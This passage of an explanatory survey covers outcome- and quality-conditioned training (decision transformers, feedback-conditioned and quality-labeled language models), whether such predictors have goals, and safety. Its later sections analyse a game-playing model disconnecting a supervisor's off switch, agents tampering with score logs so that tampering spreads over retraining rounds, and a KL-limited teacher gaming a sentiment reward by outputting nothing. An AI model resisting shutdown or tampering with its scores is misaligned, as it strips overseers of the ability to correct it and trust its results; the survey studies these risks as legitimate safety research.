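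The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics tests. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same question relative to one another. Its rewards were numerical scores from GPT-5-nano.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 27.0% |
| Fixed answers with feedback | 28.8% |
| Fixed answers, correct ones only | 30.4% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |
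| Feedback, both stages | 38.7% |

Training on only the correct answers from a fixed set worked slightly better than training on all of them with labels. When training used new answers, conditioning on feedback matched reinforcement learning. The feedback method's 0.3-point lead over GRPO is weak evidence that it is better, because its result fell to 35.3% with a smaller batch of prompts per round.

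Late in training, GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's answers higher than those from Luo and colleagues' method, even though the two methods were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that their method avoids reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better). This is plausible because their training never maximizes the score directly.

But when the requested feedback praised conciseness, short answers earned more of that praise, and training on them made the next answers even shorter. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to keep training stable. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, also warns that models trained on written criticism may learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

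### Quality labels in large-scale pretraining

Korbak and colleagues used labels mainly to keep models from producing unwanted text. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used them to make much larger models more capable. A language model rated documents for qualities such as expertise, accuracy and educational value, then gave each an overall label from "low" to "high". In the main experiments, only documents in selected mathematics and code collections were labeled, and these made up about 15% of the data.

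A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text labeled by quality averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 35.8 to 50.2. In some tests, training with labels matched ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used to rate the documents. The gains were smaller in later fine-tuning on carefully selected examples, between 0.8 and 1.7 points on average.

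Another experiment continued the training of a partly trained model. The table shows how its average score depended on the label in the prompt.

| No label | Low | Medium-low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.8 | 46.6 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 53.1 | 51.7 |

A model trained normally on the same data also scored 46.8, so the benefit appeared only when the prompt included a suitable label. Other researchers label text with its source, such as a web address. *Beyond URLs* (2025) describes a final "cool-down" phase of training, after which the model no longer needs a label in the prompt. If the labels mark quality, a cool-down on the full mixture of text could make the model produce average-quality output again.

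The highest label didn't give the best results, much as the highest target return can be a poor choice for a decision transformer. In one code collection, only about 3.5% of documents had the top label, and Cui and colleagues found that these tended to follow narrow templates. Models tried to import software libraries that the test system didn't have more often when given that label.

A quality label can also make the model reproduce features that merely accompany quality. On one programming test, the "high" label led the model to invent longer, more descriptive function names in 58% of its answers. Most of those answers failed because the test called the functions by their original names. When the prompt supplied the names, the model scored 59.4 with the "high" label, 61.5 with "low" and 52.1 with no label. Since only mathematics and code documents had labels, any label may have helped by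 indicating that the text was one of those two kinds.

Replacing labels with written critiques raised the average from 53.1 to 55.7. However, Cui and colleagues chose the best of 50 critiques by benchmark score. The same search raised the ordinary model from 46.8 to 49.6, so some of the gain from critiques may come from trying more prompts.

### Keeping bad text or deleting it

Deleting bad text also deletes useful information that comes with it. Suppose a courier firm trains a model on its email threads with customers. A filter that removes a thread because of an angry customer also removes the calm reply. If every message has its own label, the model can learn from the thread how to respond calmly to anger. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that less varied training data can make a model less robust and amplify social biases.

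Filtering can also leave too little data. Cui and colleagues trained models on mathematics text from only the top quality level, the top two or the top three, always with labels. Including lower levels improved performance. With only the top level, performance eventually declined during training, probably because training repeated the same documents too many times. Lu and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained only on Quark's best group. The share of prompts with a toxic result fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive.

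Studies of filtering also favor keeping a broad range of text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering is useful mainly for removing bad data at scale, because small high-quality collections lack diversity. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that when data is scarce and there is enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. Labeling is most attractive under those conditions. When good examples are plentiful and easy to verify, filtering is simpler and can work just as well, as it did in the first stage of the mathematics experiment.

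In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered out some harmful text, rewrote some to explain its context and risks, and turned some into examples of refusing a request. They also inserted a tag into potentially harmful passages, and the model learned to predict it. During generation, a search program favored continuations that made the tag unlikely. Korbak and colleagues instead prompted their model with the good marker to request good text.

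Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the tag. Maini and colleagues also found that when a model learned the tag only during fine-tuning, the tag's protection failed after further training on harmless data.

### Asking for the bad class

One objection to labeling is that a model trained on both good and bad answers can produce either. On one set of mathematics problems, the feedback-conditional policy was 68.5% accurate when conditioned on favorable feedback and 17.1% accurate when conditioned on a comment that the answer was incoherent and incomplete, compared with 63.8% for the base model. Luo and colleagues view this result favorably because learning from bad answers didn't prevent good performance. However, anyone who controls the feedback in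 the prompt can also make the model perform much worse.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can always insert the good label and block the bad one. For models released to the public, Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the parameters that represent the labels for low-quality text. Users then can't use those labels to request bad text, but what the model learned from such text is still in its other parameters, and a suitable prompt or further training might bring it out.

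Korbak and colleagues tested the first possibility by having another language model search for prompts that caused unwanted output. After ten rounds, the conditional models were still up to ten times better than ordinary ones at avoiding offensive language and personal information. But the prompts kept getting more effective, with no sign of leveling off, even though the good marker was always present. Filtered models had the same weakness, so deleting low-scoring documents was not a complete defense either.

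The choice between labeling and filtering text depends on the kind of harm. Cui and colleagues recommend labels for improving performance on a fixed collection of text, and cite evidence that filtering effectively suppresses unwanted abilities. A label can steer a model away from rude language, which any user could write without help. But if the information itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, labeling it still leaves it in the model.

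## Whether an outcome-conditioned predictor has goals

A courier model given a target of 48 parcels drives much like a courier who wants to deliver 48. Researchers disagree about whether that makes the target the model's goal. The question matters in practice when the usual method stops working, because a system that pursues a goal should look for another method, while an imitator may just repeat the old one.

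### Four positions

One view is that the model only predicts what successful people did, and the goal is just an input. The user can change 48 to 20 without changing the weights. The training loss also penalizes departures from the recorded frequencies. If the model gave a turn a higher probability than its frequency among punctual drivers, because of something the turn would bring about later, its predictions would be less accurate and training would correct them. This argument is strongest for inputs like those in the training data. It also applies only to the predictor. A van that follows the predictions still takes certain roads because they tend to lead to punctual arrivals.

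On another view, whether a system has goals depends only on its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. If a model reaches whatever outcome the user requests, from many starting points and despite disturbances, it makes sense to call it goal-directed, however it was trained. But behavior can fit a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

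Others attribute the goals to the people or agents that the model imitates. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a language model can infer a writer's likely beliefs and goals from a text and use them to continue it. In the essay "Simulators" from the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished a language model from the characters it simulates, much as the laws of physics differ from the things they govern. In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described chatbots as playing roles. In the courier example, a target of 48 determines which kind of driver the model imitates. The same weights can imitate a careful driver or a reckless one, so it would be odd to say that the weights have either driver's goals. This account works less well when the model reaches an outcome that nobody in the data reached or sought.

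The writer Veedrac considers the question less important than it looks. The 2022 essay "Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth" describes a language model with no goals. When a user asks how to get a lot of paperclips, it answers with a program that repeatedly asks the model what to do next and then does what the model says. The danger comes from how effective the plan is, regardless of what produced it. But a model that only samples from what people usually do is unlikely to produce an effective plan that nobody has tried.

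The dispute is partly about what "goal" means, but three tests can make it more concrete. We can change which action leads to the requested outcome and see whether the model's behavior adapts. We can request a low return and see whether the model achieves it as competently as a high one. We can also check whether the model ever uses a method absent from its training data.

### Changing what an action does

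Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares on an icy floor. It reaches the square it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other one 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese in 70% of attempts. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this from repeated attempts, it will start going left. A rock won't change size if a pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

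The formal procedure has four steps:

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Also list the mechanism behind each one, which means the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the usual location of the cheese.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, let the system learn about the change, and check whether the decision rule responds.
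3. Cut the choice off from its effects, for example by putting the mouse on a random square whatever it chose. An agent's decision rule should now stop responding.
4. Cut the other variables off from their effects too. If position no longer affects the chance of getting cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so position was only a means. The cheese is the goal.

We can apply this to a small decision transformer that chooses a road for the parcel crossing town. Suppose roadworks swap the two success rates, so the main road now succeeds on 60% of trips and the ring road on 10%, but the drivers still take the main road 80% of the time.

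| Model conditioned on success | Vans on the ring road | On-time trips |
|---|---|---|
| Before the roadworks | 60% | 40% |
| After the roadworks, same weights | 60% | 30% |
| After the roadworks, retrained on the drivers' new trips | 4% | 58% |

The frozen model doesn't respond to the roadworks, so it fails at step 2. It now does worse than the drivers, who are on time in 50% of trips. The model and its training process together do respond, and they also pass step 3. If a dispatcher assigned roads at random, ignoring the drivers' choices, those choices would no longer affect punctuality. The retrained model would then choose the main road 80% of the time, just as the drivers do, no matter which road was faster.

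Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning generally, the training process is an agent but the frozen policy usually isn't. They compare the frozen policy to a thermostat, which won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Their proof assumes that an agent always switches to the best policy, so it doesn't strictly cover the retrained parcel model, which still sends 4% of vans down the worse road.

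MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the definition doesn't settle what counts as a mechanism. The same system can pass or fail depending on how we describe it. Suppose the parcel model's input includes a traffic report, and its training data cover days when each road was faster. The frozen model will then switch roads when the report changes. We could call this adaptation to a new mechanism, or just a response to a familiar input.

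A better question may be whether new information about an action's effects can change which action is chosen. A human driver who hadn't heard about the roadworks would also take the wrong road, but someone could tell the driver about them. The basic parcel model has to be retrained to take the roadworks into account.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision, the calculation works as follows:

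1. Choose a utility function, which gives each outcome a score.
2. Predict the probability of each action as proportional to exp(k × expected utility). If k is zero, the prediction is random behavior. A large k predicts almost perfect pursuit of the goal, and a negative k predicts avoidance of it.
3. Find the k that best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Take the average log probability that this prediction gives those choices, and subtract the log probability from random guessing.

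For a mouse that can see the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time, the average log probability is −0.50, while random guessing gives −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

The table applies the same calculation to the parcel example before the roadworks, with punctuality as the goal.

| Policy | Vans on the ring road | MEG |
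|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 20% | 0.19 |
| Conditioned on success | 60% | 0.02 |
| Chance of success squared | 90% | 0.37 |
| Chance of success cubed | 98% | 0.60 |

The recorded drivers score higher than the conditioned model, although the model is on time twice as often, because MEG gives the same score for avoiding a goal as for pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random would distinguish the two. The drivers' score would then be −0.19, which would still be misleading because they take the main road out of habit and aren't trying to be late.

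With ordinary conditioning on success, the model's choice is close to 50–50 and looks almost random, but stronger conditioning on the same predictions makes the model look clearly goal-directed. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) therefore depends heavily on how strongly the user conditions on success, which is a reason to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

The score also depends on which goal is being tested. Suppose a model controlling the mouse always gets the cheese when asked to and always avoids it when asked to. If the user makes both requests equally often, the model goes toward the cheese half the time and scores zero for the goal of getting cheese. But if the utility function also includes the request, so that the goal is to do what the user asked, the score is 0.69. As MacDermott and colleagues note, the measure can't fully capture the goal-directedness of a system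 that takes instructions unless the instruction is among the variables. So the user's ability to change the goal doesn't show that the whole system has none. It may have the stable goal of producing whatever outcome is in its input.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where a policy had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score for the task's reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 as the share of random actions rose from 10% to 50%. Doubling the length of the goal region lowered the best policy's score from 37.8 to 21.4, because more policies could then succeed, which made success weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit.

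The measure also has serious limitations. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if its "goal" is defined as taking the actions it takes, so measuring a language model against its own text tells us little. The score also describes behavior only under the conditions tested. After the roadworks, the policy that scored 0.60 for punctuality would score 0.60 for being late instead. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing how a system responds to changes, as Kenton and colleagues do, may help distinguish real goals from accidental ones.

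### Inside decision transformers

Researchers can also study how the requested return affects the computation inside a model. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) notes that fewer tools exist for this than for studying language models, and much of the evidence comes from very small networks.

Joseph Bloom started one such project at the suggestion of Paul Colognese. For *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom trained a decision transformer with one layer and two attention heads, which each compute attention separately. The model earned up to 1 point for crossing a grid to a goal square. If it walked into a wall or a moving obstacle, it lost 1 point and the attempt ended. The training data came from a PPO agent as it learned the task.

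| Requested return | Walls | Moving obstacles | Goal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Does not avoid | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

When the user requests a return of −1, the model becomes clumsy and also stays away from the goal. It doesn't seem to walk into the nearest wall, although walls don't move and hitting one would be a simpler way to lose a point. The model avoids walls mainly because of how it encodes the view, which happens before the requested return can have any effect.

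Bloom traced some of these behaviors to individual components by replacing the output of one component at a time with its average. Replacing the first attention head's output made the model enter the goal from above even when the request was −1, and replacing the second's made it walk into obstacles when the request was 0.9.

The return input pushes the model toward moving forward rather than turning right, and a higher return strengthens that push. When an object is directly ahead, the second head shifts its attention from the return to the view. This removes the push forward and, if the object is an obstacle, adds a push against moving forward. The mechanism looks like a set of rules that link a requested return and an object ahead to an action. Nothing in it resembles a search for actions that would produce the return. Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence,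 and a task this simple may not need more than rules.

Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, had three layers and a harder task. It first saw either a key or a ball, then had to walk down a corridor and choose the matching object. Bloom reports in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* that the model walked to the matching object when the requested return was high and to the other object when the requested return was 0. In one of the four layouts, a high requested return made the model turn around to look at the first object again before choosing. With a requested return of 0, it turned toward the wrong object 88% of the time without looking back, so it already had information about which choice would fail.

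When Bloom moved the model off its usual route, requesting a return of 0 made its actions much more scattered. Two thirds of the training attempts came from an agent with a lot of added randomness, which presumably produced most of the failures. Requesting 0 may therefore partly prompt the model to imitate that erratic agent. This supports the view that the model imitates particular agents instead of pursuing a return.

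*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* describes an internal signal for whether the first object was a key or a ball. Reversing this signal directly usually reversed the model's choice of left or right. Adding two decoy objects to the model's first view had nearly the same effect, mostly 80% to 90% as strong as swapping the real object. The model mostly used the signal to pick the matching object when the requested return was high and the other object when it was low. We would expect a goal-directed system to use the same information for opposite ends in this way. But the analysis doesn't explain how the requested return causes the switch, so the model could instead have learned a rule for each case.

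Other models also contain information about outcomes and goals. Chen and colleagues trained a version of the decision transformer to predict its own return in the Key-to-Door task. Its estimated chance of success changed during each attempt, and it attended particularly to the steps where the player picked up the key or reached the door. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer transformer trained on goal-directed behavior without labels for the goals. A simple classifier could identify the current subgoal from the network's activations about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onward. This fits Andreas's argument that such models infer the goals of those they imitate, though a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use to choose actions.

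Some decision transformers barely respond to the requested return. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in a model that controlled a four-legged robot. When the model predicted an action, its first layer put a lot of attention on states and very little on returns. Their RADT variant, which makes the model attend to the return, reduced the average gap between requested and achieved returns by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games. A model that performs well regardless of the requested return doesn't have that return as its goal in any useful sense.

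### Different systems, different answers

The case for attributing goals is weakest for a frozen return-conditioned model. It doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, unless its input reveals the change and its training covered similar cases. It can sometimes fail when conditioned on a low return, but it tends to fail in ways found in its data. It can look strongly goal-directed in familiar conditions, and describing it that way helps predict its behavior there, but the description becomes misleading when conditions change.

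The case for having goals is much stronger for a *planner that searches*. The Trajectory Transformer compares possible futures and keeps those with the highest predicted returns. If an engineer corrects its predictions about a slow ring road, it can choose another route without any examples of drivers avoiding that road. If the engineer reverses the scoring, it will search for bad routes just as systematically. The goal belongs to the whole system, since the predictor inside it only estimates what would happen. Veedrac's concern applies most directly here, because the search can combine familiar steps into a plan that no one in the recorded data chose.

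The weights of a *history-trained model* are frozen too, but its input shows what happened after its earlier actions. If the better slot machine changes from one task to the next, the model can detect this and switch. It should therefore count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, at least for changes like those in its training. The user can't request a low return, but can change what earns a reward. It is less clear whether the model would pursue an unfamiliar kind of reward, since it may only be identifying which of its training tasks it faces.

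The claim that the goal is only an input is harder to defend for a model retrained on its own successes. Training can put a goal into the weights even if the model never had an outcome as input. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate people playing a video game in which players leave a starting area by one of three launch pads. The model used all three, as people do. After reinforcement learning with a reward that favored one pad, it consistently went to that pad.

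Repeated conditioning on success, which converges to an optimal policy under the right conditions, has a similar effect. The first parcel model sends only 10% of vans down the ring road when the user asks for a late arrival, because most late trips used the main road. After three rounds of conditioning on success, 98% of vans take the ring road, so nearly all the new records, including those of late trips, are of vans on that road. A model trained on those records sends 96% of vans down the ring road even when the user asks for a late arrival.

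## What conditioning on success means for safety

A system that maximizes a score may raise it in a harmful way that nobody anticipated. A model conditioned on success should be less likely to do this, because it starts from what people did. Exact conditioning never introduces an action that nobody took, and it limits how much more likely the actions people did take can become.

Records also reflect values that the score leaves out. If couriers never cut across a playground to save time, a model that imitates the punctual ones won't either, even though the score is based only on parcels delivered. Training on a fixed set of records also avoids dangerous trial and error.

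These advantages depend on the situation being familiar. If a van strays onto the playground, the log contains no example of what to do next, and the network could output almost anything.

### Tests with wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested whether policies trained on fixed data still behave well when the rewards are wrong. They trained about 16,000 policies using five methods, including the decision transformer. Some policies learned from the true rewards, and others from zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with the sign reversed. The decision transformer's target came from the top 10% of attempts, ranked by the rewards in its data. With reversed rewards, its target therefore came from the attempts that were worst by the true rewards.

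On 15 robot-arm tasks, the decision transformer performed almost equally well with all four kinds of reward. It was also mostly insensitive to the rewards on several datasets for the walking and hopping robots. This supports the safety case, but the same insensitivity to bad scores may also limit how much the model responds to good ones.

Good behavior also depended on the data. In many of the walking and hopping datasets, an attempt ended when the robot fell, so the longest records showed good behavior. In HalfCheetah, all attempts had the same length, and policies trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than the recorded behavior. Li and colleagues warn that data can also be biased against what the user wants.

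Imitating one action at a time doesn't guarantee safety either. In a small grid with lava, a cautious planner reached the goal even when trained with wrong rewards, while behavior cloning failed. Each cloned action appeared in the data, but a sequence of them could lead to a state that didn't. The paper's safety proof covers several methods that avoid such states over the long term, but it doesn't cover the decision transformer.

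### A player with an off switch

In *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, Raymond D (2024) applies the safety case to a system that could prevent its own shutdown. "Corrigible" means roughly that a system accepts correction. In the example, a player tries to get a high score in an Atari game, but in 1% of games a supervisor presses a button that stops the player and sets the reward to zero. The player can disconnect the button without penalty.

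A player that maximizes reward disconnects the button immediately, whereas a predictor conditioned on winning does so only as often as recorded winners did. Suppose recorded players disconnect it in 1% of games and win half the games that nobody interrupts. If disconnecting it raises their chance of winning from 49.5% to 50%, then 1.01% of winners disconnected it. Conditioning on winning therefore raises the model's rate from 1% to 1.01%. Sampling at a lower temperature would lower this rate.

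Raymond D expects the example to no longer hold if the supervisor has to act twice. If a second press always follows the first, then every recorded player who won after a first press must have disconnected the button. By Bayes' rule, a model conditioned on winning would disconnect it every time it saw a first press, even if players rarely disconnected it overall.

An ambitious target can have a similar effect. In the comments on *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, a reader considers a supervisor who might press the button at any step. Suppose the chance of a press is 1% at each step and reaching the requested score takes 500 steps. A player who leaves the button connected lasts that long only 0.7% of the time, so disconnecting it at the start makes the score about 150 times as likely. If 1% of recorded players disconnect it, they make up about 60% of those who reach the score.

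These results follow from Bayes' rule and assume exact conditioning. Raymond D reports no experiment, and the rule does not determine how a trained network would respond to a score that no recorded player reached.

### When the score was wrong

Conditioning on success actually means conditioning on *recorded* success. Suppose 10 of a courier firm's 10,000 shift records come from drivers who tampered with the delivery log and got the maximum score. A user asks for shifts with at least a certain score:

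| Requested score | Honest matches | Tampered matches | Tampered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by 20% of honest shifts | 1,998 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Reached by 0.1% of honest shifts | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Reached by no honest shift | 0 | 10 | 100% |

With the modest request, tampering is about five times as common among the matches as in the full log. This limited increase is the same protection that a quantilizer gives, which disappears as the request becomes more extreme. In the last row, the model follows the records correctly, but tampering is the only behavior it has learned to imitate.

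Conditioning on an exact score below the maximum would exclude the tampered shifts. But many methods condition on the highest return in the data, which here would select only those shifts.

Unintentional measurement errors can cause the same problem. If huge errors are more common than outstanding work, an extreme score is usually the result of an error. The language models that invented longer function names when given the "high" quality label are a mild example of a score favoring the wrong thing.

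A request can also change whose work the model predicts. If asked for a research paper better than any human has written, a language model may predict what an AI system would write, and that system's aims could differ from a human author's.

### Staying near a predictor or near people

Even with honest records, a model that stays close to its predictions of people can still stray from what those people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The argument is also relevant to conditioning. Requesting an outcome with predicted probability p moves the distribution over whole attempts by a KL divergence of log(1/p). With natural logarithms, a one-in-22,000 outcome moves it by about 10 nats.

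A careful predictor can't rule out every strange action in a new situation. For example, nothing recorded before the first July snowfall contradicts the rule "behave normally until the first snowfall in July, then do whatever maximizes the score". If the rule adds 30 bits to the shortest program that describes the people's behavior, an ideal predictor that gives shorter programs more weight assigns it a weight of about one in a billion relative to normal behavior. That weight is tiny, but following the rule lowers the log-probability of the system's behavior by only about 21 nats in total, however long the system follows it.

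Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, after a simple event that has never happened before, some policy gets a nearly maximal score while staying within a small KL divergence of the predictor. The bound on this divergence depends on how complicated the event and the score are to describe, but not on how safely the people in the training data behaved. More data helps by making the remaining new events more complicated, but this happens extremely slowly.

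The proof concerns an idealized predictor that no computer can run, so the researchers also tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and another was trained to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The researchers capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

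With the 20-nat KL limit, the teacher learned to output nothing. The student then also output nothing, which the sentiment program scored as neutral. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, and staying silent after that added little. With the 10-nat limit, the teacher moved toward the same behavior with less success. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in 85%.

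The experiment shows that a trained policy can exploit a simple behavior to which its predictor assigns a low but nonzero probability. It doesn't test conditioning itself, and the behavior was unhelpful rather than catastrophic.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person being imitated gives it, and asks for help the rest of the time. Suppose a driver can take either the ring road or the main road, and two plausible models give the ring road probabilities of 60% and 20%. The imitator takes the ring road 20% of the time, takes the main road 40% of the time and asks for help the remaining 40%. If an accurate model of the driver is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than the driver is. No one knows a practical way to compute this imitator for large systems,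 so the case for its safety advantage is based on proofs.

### Training on its own successes

A model that only imitates people has limited room to surpass them. *Online generative modeling* starts with records of human behavior, then has the model act, adds its attempts to the records and trains it on the expanded set. As with other retraining, the results must be real, because, as Korbak points out, training on results the model imagined would not change it on average.

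The new records weaken the safety case because staying near the data no longer means staying near what people did. If tampering with the score works, it can become common and successful in the data. Supporters of the method argue that this would happen gradually enough for people to notice. Suppose the model aims for the top 5% of 10,000 stored attempts, and one attempt tampers with the score. Only 1 of the top 500 attempts then involves tampering, and a model that tampered every time would predict the other 499 badly.

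That argument holds for one round, but tampering can spread quickly over several. The table assumes that tampered attempts always reach the top 5% and that the model imitates them exactly as often as they occur there. In the last column, half the stored attempts always come from people, a safeguard supporters have suggested.

| Round | Tampered share of the top 5%, model's attempts only | With half human records |
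|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The human records hardly delay the outcome, because tampered attempts push them out of the top 5%. A fixed, realistic target would be safer, because tampering has no further advantage once honest attempts reach the target as reliably as tampered ones.

Disconnecting the off switch becomes common much more slowly, because it makes winning only 1% more likely. Each round of retraining increases the odds of disconnecting by about 1%, so starting from 1% of games, it would take about 460 rounds to reach half. A commenter on *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* points out that repeated conditioning converges to the policy most likely to produce recorded success. In this case, that policy disconnects the off switch.

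Critics of online generative modeling doubt that the change would be gradual even within one round. A capable model might generalize from a single tampered attempt or learn about a loophole from text. Supporters reply that training teaches the model to imitate attempts that got the requested score, not to look for any way to get it.

This reply is weaker when an honest attempt has gone badly. If honest play can no longer reach the target, the only recorded attempts that reached it from that point may be ones that involved tampering. The model would then be right to predict tampering, just as it would be right to predict disconnecting the button after a first press.

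People could give the first tampered attempts a low score, but they would have to detect them first. So far, the debate has consisted mainly of arguments rather than experiments. One suggested experiment uses a small game in which a robot should water tomatoes but can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. Researchers could count how many rounds of training it takes for the robot to use the bucket often.

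### Asking for safety as well as a high return

If the records also measure harm, the user can request a high return and low harm. A *constrained decision transformer* takes a target for harm, called the *cost*, as well as a target return, and updates both in the same way. A courier firm might ask for 48 parcels and no more than two speeding violations.

The model treats the cost target as a number to match rather than a limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier bound for return conditioning to this case, replacing return coverage with the probability that a recorded attempt has both the requested return and the requested cost. Even if 10% of shifts deliver 48 parcels and 10% have two violations, almost no shifts may have both, because drivers speed to reach 48. The bound is then too loose to be useful.

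The printed theorem also limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the target, while safety requires a limit on how far the cost can rise above it. The same reasoning should give such a limit, since the cost of each step has a maximum, but that limit would be just as loose when matching attempts are rare.

Wachi and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and search for a safe pair of targets:

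1. Train a constrained decision transformer on recorded data.
2. Start with a pair of targets already known to keep the average cost below the limit.
3. Run the model and record its actual return and cost. Use these to estimate the results for nearby targets, with a margin of uncertainty.
4. Try a new pair only if even the pessimistic estimate of its cost is below the limit.
5. When the safe region stops growing, look for the pair in it with the highest return.

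With a chosen high probability, every pair of targets the method tries provably keeps the average cost within the limit. The proof requires that small changes in the targets cause only small changes in cost, and that the uncertainty estimates are accurate. The theory behind those estimates also assumes a nearly deterministic environment and data that cover the requested pair. Even then, individual attempts can exceed the limit, and the method finds the best targets for the trained model, which may not produce the best safe policy.

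Wachi and colleagues' method kept the average cost within the limit in all nine simulated robot tasks. The constrained decision transformer, with its cost target set to the limit, exceeded the limit in two tasks and reached more than twice the limit in one. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe trials may still occur in practice because their method's estimates can be wrong.

Bai and colleagues change the training instead. Their method, RCDT, gives more weight to attempts with high returns and low costs, uses a value function to favor good actions, and adds a cost penalty that grows when the estimated cost is too high. The table covers 34 simulated tasks and averages the costs for each task over three cost limits. The TraC method learns to imitate desirable attempts and avoid undesirable ones.

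| Method | Tasks over the limit | Average return, navigation and speed-limit tasks | Average return, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all attempts | 27 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Cloning only safe attempts | 6 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 11 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| TraC | 4 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| RCDT | 5 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Conditioning on cost was much safer than cloning everything. Discarding the unsafe attempts kept within the limit even more often, but had lower returns. RCDT had the highest returns and nearly the best safety record. But averaging over three limits can hide violations of the strictest one, and neither RCDT nor TraC was safe in every task.

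These experiments test only whether a model can avoid harms that the simulator records correctly, such as collisions and speeding. For models that can alter the record of their costs or disconnect their off switch, the evidence still comes from Bayes' rule and thought experiments.
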